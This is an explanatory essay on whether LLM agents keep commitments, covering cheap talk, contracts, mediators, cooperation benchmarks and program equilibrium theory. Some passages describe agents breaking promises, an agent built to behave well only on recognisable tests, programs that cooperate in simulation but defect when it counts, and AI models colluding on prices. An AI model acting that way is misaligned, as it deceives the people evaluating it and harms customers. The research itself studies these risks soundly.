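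Announcing a move can make an agent more predictable even when nothing binds it to the announcement. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play four ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Agents changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages and 63.8% without, and messages raised average payoffs in all four games. Most of the improvement came from two models that otherwise switched actions almost every round. The experiment measured how steadily the agents acted, not whether they did what their messages had announced, so it doesn't show that they keep their promises.

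### Whether a model can predict what it will do

To make a sincere promise, an agent needs some idea of what it will do when the time comes. Language models have this over very short intervals. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents that state a decision and then act on it. When the decision was explicitly labeled, the action failed to match it in only 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.8% for another. The apparent mismatch rate was above 20% when software had to guess the decision from free text, because the agents mentioned several options before settling on one.

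The apparent rate was above 20% when software inferred the decision from free text, because the agents mentioned several options before choosing one.

*When Agents Lie* leaves a slightly longer interval between planning and acting, and the models did less well. In the bill-splitting game, the final action matched the private plan at least 99% of the time for all three models. In the volunteering game, it matched only 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 64% for Claude, where chance would give 50%. Some of these changes were sensible, since the best choice in that game depends on what the others announce. But an agent whose plans change with every message it reads is not in a good position to make unconditional promises.

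*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested prediction over a wider range of situations. The researchers measured how often models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They also asked the models to predict those rates, and scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

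| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies. They also described themselves too favourably, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better, although the data cannot rule out a small improvement. Training a model on records of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model's answers partly described how it had behaved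 before the training.

Promising is arguably different from forecasting. Someone who promises to come to a march decides to come and then sticks to the decision, without consulting statistics about their own attendance. A model could in principle do the same without any self-knowledge, but something would have to make it act on the decision when the time came. The games provide little evidence that announcing a decision reliably does this.

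Asking an agent for a stronger pledge does not help much either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), all three models pledged strong compliance in every condition, then failed to comply under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of baseline runs. These rates are low, but because every agent gave the same assurance, the pledges could not be used to predict which runs would fail. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Houser in which human observers overestimated how often people keep promises and could not reliably distinguish kept promises from broken ones.

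A counterparty can predict a model's behaviour better from measured behaviour in the same situation, even that of other models, than by asking the model. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's own with a correlation of 0.53, higher than any method that involved asking it. This may not help someone hiring an agent, though. On one of the two evaluations of whether agents follow a policy while doing a job, where models differ most from each other, the correlation was −0.09.

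## Contracts and mediators enforced from outside

The models in these games faced no penalty for breaking an announcement. An outside enforcer can change that by moving payoffs between the players or making moves on their behalf. This gives a model whose only goal is the highest payoff a reason to cooperate, without changing the model or its goal.

### Three changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the family and the agency, a lone defector gets 3 and the other side gets 0. Suppose both sides sign a contract under which a third party collects an amount t from a lone defector and gives it to the other side. Economists call t a side payment.

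| | Agency cooperates | Agency defects |
|---|---|---|
| Family cooperates | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| Family defects | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator t. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If t is above 1, cooperation is dominant because it is better in both cases. Both players should be willing to sign, since they get 2 each with the contract and would both defect and get 1 each without it. Unlike a simple fine, the side payment also compensates the player who kept to the deal. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this example with a payment of 1.5.

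Christoffersen and colleagues also prove a much more general result. They consider games in which the players can observe everything and one of them may propose any contract, which the others can only accept or reject. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game yields the highest possible total payoff. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response from every point in the game onward, so nobody relies on threats they would not carry out.)

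However, the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total payoff is 4, and the other player will sign as long as it ends up with the 1 it would get without a contract. The proposer can therefore charge 1 for signing and finish with 3. If several players can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player then has three options, with these payoffs:

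| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too. This requires no payments. But a player who expects the other to defect without delegating gains nothing by delegating, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

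Repetition can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer if the players meet again and remember what happened. Suppose each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. The game lasts five rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates expects 5 × 2 = 10. A player who defects immediately gets 3, then 1 in each of an expected four further rounds, for a total of 7. With a continuation probability of δ, cooperating does at least as well as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is 0.5 or more.

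Repeated interaction does little to help a family that books only once. Reputation extends the idea to changing partners, who can see how a player treated others. It is harder to get right, because a player who defects against a known cheat is punishing the cheat and should not lose its good name. Observers therefore need to know who the player was facing and how that partner had behaved before. A reputation that takes this into account is called higher-order reputation.

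### How the devices compare with real models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested these devices on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a common pool. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

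The researchers first prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and higher-order reputation can each sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any combination of actions that leaves every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and higher-order reputation, this holds provided the game is likely enough to continue. The proof does not rule out other equilibria, including one in which everyone refuses to sign and defects.

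The researchers told each model to maximise its own points but did not name the games. Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8. For contracts and mediation, every player designed a proposal, all the players voted, and the winning proposal was used in the game. A contract took effect only if every player signed it, and software then made the payments. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

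The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switched to whichever models scored better.

| Device | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.23 | not measured |
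| Simple reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, nearly all the models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most games, and selection drove it out because the others exploited it. With contracts, mediation or repetition, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other. This is encouraging for marketplace designers, since competition between agents would then strengthen cooperation. However, the selection was calculated from recorded payoffs, and no model learned or looked for new ways around the rules, as the developers of a competing agent might.

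### Why devices that are equal in theory differ in practice

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable once everyone expects it. The devices differ in how much a model has to work out about the other players before it comes to expect cooperation.

A good contract leaves a model little to work out, because once everyone has signed, cooperating is best whatever the others do. The group needs only one sound proposal, and the models usually produced one. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, and 81% did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Delegating to a mediator is nearly as simple, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do it. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap between contracts and mediation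 mainly to these two models, and the gap closed once selection had made them rare.

Repetition requires each player to guess how the others will respond later, which is harder in more complicated games. Repetition scored 0.89 in the trust game but only 0.33 in the public goods game, where each player has two others to predict. Contracts scored between 0.71 and 0.88 in all four games.

Reputation requires the most inference, and the models handled it badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Higher-order reputation, the version the theorem covers, gave the models more information but scored lower than the simpler version. Human players also tend to judge reputations by simple rules, so the theory may assume players can use more information than most of them can.

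Contracts move payoffs between players, so some can end up with more than they would get from full cooperation and others with much less. This drawback doesn't show in the average. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts and Claude 0.56, though Claude's figure varied a great deal between runs. Under repetition, all six models scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

An earlier trial also suggests that contracts work best when they are simple. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, let GPT-4 agents propose contracts in which they could set only the payment size. Total payoffs rose by 200% in a Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% in a public goods game and 33% in a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply. The agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. The researchers ran each game only five to ten times, so the percentages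 are rough.

In a busier setting, honest agents did worse with contracts than with talk alone. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods for 200 rounds. From round 51 the researchers added programmed cheats, and by the end there were 16. The honest agents' total payoff was 1,209 when they could only talk, 1,556 with a mediator and 1,130 with contracts.

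The contracts failed partly because agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out each one, and the number of trades dropped from 12,563 to 2,717. Using the mediator took one action and cost nothing. Another problem with the contracts was that agents breached 21.3% of those that fell due, although the penalty was twice what a traded unit was worth to its buyer. Some of those breaches may have come from the programmed cheats.

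The market also had a different baseline from *CoopEval*. Its agents met repeatedly and kept records of each partner, so they already had reasons to deal honestly, and a contract had less to add. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once with a single model, so the ranking could change on another run. Still, the result suggests that a sound device can be too cumbersome for agents to use.

### Contracts written as code and in ordinary language

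In *CoopEval* a contract is a short list of payments, which leaves little to interpret, but real agreements are usually in words. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) compared the two forms using a benchmark called CT-Bench.

Two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On another 40, only one player needs help, and on the remaining 20, neither does.

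In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later steps rather than swapping chips, and they can refuse when the time comes. This gives whoever gets across first a reason to stop paying. Six models, each told to be selfish, played against copies of themselves. On average they failed to honour 32% of these promises, though some failures occurred because a player had run out of chips.

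The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the code version, a language model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares, stating who would supply chips for whom. Both players had to approve the list, and software then moved the chips automatically. A player who could not supply a promised chip scored zero. In the ordinary-language version, the negotiation itself served as the contract, and a language model judge reread it at each step to check whether it covered the move.

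On the boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. The code contracts helped some models far more than others, as these figures for all 80 boards show:

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finish, no contract | Both finish, code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
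| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

Nearly all the benefit went to the three models that had been getting stuck. Llama 4 Scout broke half of its promises but gained nothing from a contract, so the benefit did not come only from preventing broken promises. The contracts also settled in advance who would pay for what, which some models otherwise failed to arrange.

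The reason agreements in words did worse than no contract at all is less obvious. The judge does not seem to have been careless, since the researchers found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves that it approved, although this check would not reveal moves that it wrongly rejected. Under both kinds of contract, players agreed on about 2.6 of the four squares they needed between them per game, so they still had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with code contracts but only 1.4 with ordinary-language contracts. When players turned down a deal, they explained that they already had a contract in 94% of cases under ordinary-language contracts and 74% under code contracts. One plausible explanation is that a long, friendly negotiation leaves the impression that everything is settled, whereas a list of squares shows what is missing.

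A contract can also benefit one principal more than the other. On the boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised that player's average score by 68% and brought the other player no significant gain. A firm whose agent holds the stronger position may therefore gain nothing from deals that sound fair.

The main results come from six models playing copies of themselves, usually once per board. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. When GPT-4.1 played every board five times, its results with ordinary-language contracts differed by 10 percentage points from those of a single run, so the 46% is less certain than the 79%.

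A smaller test paired different models on the boards where both needed help. Such a pairing is closer to the family's situation than self-play is. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a code contract, Qwen3-30B averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5, so the contract protected the more reliable player and left the other better off too.

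### What enforcement presupposes

Enforcement looks easy in these experiments because the software that runs the game records every move, controls every player's points and never makes a mistake. Outside a game, somebody has to provide all of this.

Somebody has to observe what the agent did, because a contract can punish a player only if its terms can depend on who deviated. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem requires this. When detection is uncertain, the payment t has to be larger. If a third party catches a lone defector with probability p, the expected payment is p × t, and cooperation is dominant only if t is above 1/p. If one breach in four is detected, t must exceed 4, which is more than the 3 that a defector stands to gain from the whole deal. The same contract could therefore enforce a promise about the hotel's rating, which the family can check, but not a promise to take no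 hidden commission.

The parties to a contract also need something they can transfer. A payment can make up for an overpriced hotel but not for a leaked passport, and as Tewolde and colleagues point out, some things do not have the same value for everyone who receives them. A mediator avoids this problem by preventing the bad move instead of charging for it, but the parties must give the mediator control of that move.

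The contract's terms also have to cover what actually happens. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations open, as nearly all real ones do. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that under incomplete contracts no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish players do and what would be best for the group. Agents that give some weight to the other side's welfare can close it. In the family's case, a contract about budget and ratings doesn't cover a strike that cancels the flight, so what the agency's agent does in a strike depends on its own dispositions and instructions.

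Finally, someone has to pay for a breach. The agent itself is a poor candidate, since the worst consequence it faces is termination (*The Agent Economy*, 2026). The law generally holds the principal liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

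Liability gives the agency a reason to control its agent, but it does not directly affect the agent. In the experiments, the penalty was deducted from the points that the model had been told to maximise, whereas in the travel deal the agency pays it. The agent's conduct changes only if the agency responds by choosing a better model, stricter instructions or safer tools. Liability also depends on the agency being solvent and on the family being willing to pursue a claim that may be worth only a few hundred euros.

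A deposit avoids the need to sue. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could put up computing resources that they forfeit for a breach, or leave their fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until someone has verified the work. It also suggests making an agent's audit record public so that its reputation is at stake. That works only if the agent cannot escape a bad record by taking a new name. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a standard meant to help with this, ERC-8004, which uses public registries on a blockchain for agents' identities, reputations and validation records. The registries hold only links and digital fingerprints, and the evidence itself is stored elsewhere.

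Escrow can run on a blockchain too. In a smart contract, a program holds the money and releases it when a stated condition is met, so neither side can withhold it afterwards. This works well for conditions that a program can test. A program can't test whether a hotel was pleasant, so some systems appoint another agent to judge the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that this evaluator becomes the weak point, because the provider could bribe it, secretly run it, or flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities. Ciliberto and colleagues propose releasing the payment only when the agent supplies a proof that the work is complete, but both sides must still trust the third party that runs the check.

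## Programs that read each other's source code

Contracts and mediators need an outsider who watches the players and can move their money or act for them. Players don't need penalties if each hands its decision to a program and the programs can read each other's code before they act. A program can then carry out a conditional promise such as "I will cooperate if you will."

Suppose the family and the agency play their Prisoner's Dilemma this way, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. Each side submits a program to a computer, which gives each program the other's source code, runs both and carries out the moves they output. Each side is bound because only the program it submitted can make its move.

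### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that both sides can cooperate in this game by submitting the same very short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program always finishes because it compares the two texts without running the other program.

Neither side can gain by submitting a different program. Suppose the agency has submitted this one. If the family submits the same text, both programs cooperate and the family gets 2. If the family submits any other text, the agency's program defects, and the family gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The family therefore does best with the identical program, and the same reasoning applies to the agency. Tennenholtz calls a combination of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

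The program predates the term. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit it to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. They call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with identical copies of itself.

Both programs defect if the family's version has one extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two programs with the same logic also defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The two sides therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write their programs separately or want them to do anything complicated.

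Looser tests of an opponent's source code are easy to fool. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner included those words but defected anyway.

### Good and bad equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, which game theorists call a folk theorem. It uses each player's threat point, the payoff a player gets when the others choose the strategies that hurt it most and it responds as well as it can. In symbols, player i's threat point is

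vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The theorem states that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point.

The proof extends the exact-copy program. The new program lists what each player should do and how the others should punish each player who deviates. If all the submitted programs match, each takes the action listed for its player. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to its threat point.

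In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1, since the worst the other side can do is defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, but so are much less attractive outcomes. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. If the agency were the less cooperative player, it would get 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and the family would get 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The family would still not gain by submitting a different program, because the agency's program would then defect and leave it with at most 1. The family would have nothing to lose by refusing only if the agency cooperated half the time or less.

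Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If the agency submits a program that ignores the family's code and always defects, the family can do no better than defect as well. Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to coordinate on it.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would cooperate with any program that cooperates back, however the other program is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

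Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed wrongly that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect.

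The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ P for "the proof system proves P". The theorem says:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P, so it cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

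For two FairBots, the programs' code provides the required link between proof and truth. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B.
2. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
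4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove A ∧ B.

Both programs can therefore find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. We already know that □C → C. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate", or in symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). The argument then runs as follows:

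1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove □Ψ → C, which is what Ψ says. It can also prove □Ψ by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of C, so □Ψ → □C.
2. Since □C → C, it follows that □Ψ → C.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says, so we have proved Ψ.
4. Ψ now has a proof, so □Ψ is true, and C follows.

This argument works whether or not C is a good outcome. Critch and colleagues show this with two programs that search only for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot, a bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other side will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. When k is large, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot looks friendlier because it cooperates by default. In each case, the prediction the programs try to prove becomes self-fulfilling.

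The limit on proof length matters because no real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues mainly studied programs with unlimited proof search. The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that the argument still works for programs that stop searching after k characters, if k is above some threshold. The two programs can use different limits. Programs with too small a limit fail to prove simple facts. For example, a CupodBot limited to 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that this program defects is longer than 10 characters.

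Proof-based programs can cooperate despite differences in wording. Two FairBots can do so even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate. If the family's program always cooperated, FairBot would cooperate with it but PrudentBot would defect.

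The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. If a program tries every possible text in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so a programmer who already knows the proof can have the program try it first. That helps only with opponents whose code is simple enough to reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. Whether a model's weights can serve as readable code at all is a separate question.

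### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. The obvious design runs the opponent with the first program's code as input, then copies the opponent's move. But when two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, so neither program ever makes a move.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem by having the program cooperate, with a small probability ε, without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program runs its opponent and copies the result. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each new simulation has probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 programs on average.

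The small chance of unconditional cooperation gives a defector a little to gain, but not enough. Suppose the family submits Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05 and the agency submits one that always defects. The family's program cooperates 5% of the time, so the agency expects 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1. It would get 2 by submitting the same program as the family. More generally, if the agency's program cooperates with probability q, the family's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the agency expects

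1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q).

This increases with q as long as ε is below one half, so the agency does best by always cooperating.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each simulation works like an earlier round, so the program can imitate a longer relationship even though the family books only once. The probability that there was an earlier round is 1 − ε. With these payoffs, cooperation requires that probability to be at least 0.5, the same threshold as for players who actually meet repeatedly and punish any defection forever.

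Simulation depends only on what the other program does, so it works however the code is written, even if nobody can understand it. But the family must be able to run the agency's program in full. The program must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect when the result counts.

With three players, the process may never end if each program simulates both of the others, because with ε = 0.05 each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help, because the program may be unable to determine whether that opponent's defection was unprovoked or was punishment for another player.

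Cooper and colleagues found a way around this for programs that can all read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to choose a position in an imaginary repeated game, then simulates every program at earlier positions until it reaches the start. These programs can sustain any folk-theorem payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. The researchers also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

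### Checking the theory by computer

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the theory that the proof checker Lean has verified. This version covers programs with limited proof searches and is about 159,000 lines long. Language model agents wrote most of it in about two months. Readers still have to trust Lean itself, ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean, and an existing library of logic.

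The work settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so a natural argument treats them as mirror images. The obstacle was that the swap might change which proofs the programs could find within their limits.

Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It represents the actions as 0 and 1 but does not specify which number stands for which action. Swapping the actions therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so DupocBot and CupodBot always choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. This result holds for every search limit k but is specific to this proof system.

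The researchers also corrected an error in the earlier paper about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone when its search limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the statement the program tries to prove is true if the program defects. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

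The Lean proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself. The other nine remain open because one program would have to prove within its limit that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

### When programs see each other only in part

All these results assume that each side reads exactly the code that will run. Tennenholtz's computer guarantees this by running both programs itself. But the agency runs its own agent, and the family may know only which company made the model or how the agent performed in some tests.

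Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. If the belief identifies the opponent with certainty, the game is Tennenholtz's. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and both sides defect.

Between these extremes, what matters is whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, reading each other's programs adds nothing, because the only pure equilibria (those in which nobody chooses a program at random) have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Suppose the family tests the agency's agent on ten sample bookings. The agency could submit an agent that behaves well on those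 ten and favours partner hotels on all others. The tests constrain the agency only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real bookings.

The researchers tested eight simple programs to see how much information programs need to cooperate. One always cooperates, one always defects, four simulate their opponent against other programs, and the last two are DupocBot and CupodBot. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

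The researchers adapted each program to act on a belief about which opponent it faces. The program cooperates if the combined probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with is at least a threshold α, which the researchers call its caution. At a caution of 0.8, for instance, that probability must be at least 80%.

The researchers varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A transparency of 0.4 means the information removes 40% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent is. They tried behavioural information, under which programs that act alike are hard to tell apart, and syntactic information, under which programs with similar code are hard to tell apart. At each step they calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations that started with random mixes of programs and in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

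With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Adding two programs, each designed to defect against one particular proof-based program, lowered that share to 97.5%.

With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

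| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated some of the time. More cautious programs needed more information, and programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

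The exact thresholds are tentative because they depend on an assumption about the pairings that the Lean proofs leave open. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it also appears at some lower levels and not others, so there is no single threshold. The experiment also used a fixed set of programs, none of them a language model, and nobody could submit a new one built to resemble a cooperator. A real agency could try this, and the theorem about undetectable changes suggests that it might succeed.

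A still simpler approach gives each program a single number that measures how similar it is to its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues cite *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) as an example. The idea resembles an argument that Barasz and colleagues trace to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s: two equally rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should choose the action that is better when both take it. Agents that run on the same model might reason this way about each other. But a similarity score is useful only if it reflects the decision at stake. The family's and the agency's agents could share a model and nearly all their instructions but differ in one line about partner hotels.

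### Threats and collusion

A program that others can read can make a demand as credibly as an offer. Suppose the agency publishes its program first. If the family's program always cooperates, the agency's program cooperates 51% of the time and defects the rest of the time. If the family's program does anything else, the agency's program always defects. The family can see that it will get 1.02 by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise. If it always cooperates, the agency gets 2.49.

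The family could protect itself by publishing its own program first, one that cooperates only with programs that always cooperate in return. The agency would then get 2 by cooperating fully and at most 1 by insisting on its demand. Oesterheld mentions a similar rule in state policy, "We don't negotiate with terrorists." Such a rule discourages threats only if the other side knows about it before making one. If both sides publish incompatible demands, both programs defect and each side gets 1. Being able to commit therefore gives each side a reason to hurry, and a mistake can leave both worse off than if they had negotiated.

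Cooperation between the players can also harm people outside the game. For example, when shops promise to match any competitor's price, a competitor who cuts prices will not win many customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that in some models of price competition, such promises make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. In the vending machine test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price-fixing agreement by charging one cent less. If the three models had been able to read and rely on each other's pricing programs, the agreement might have held, and customers would have paid more.

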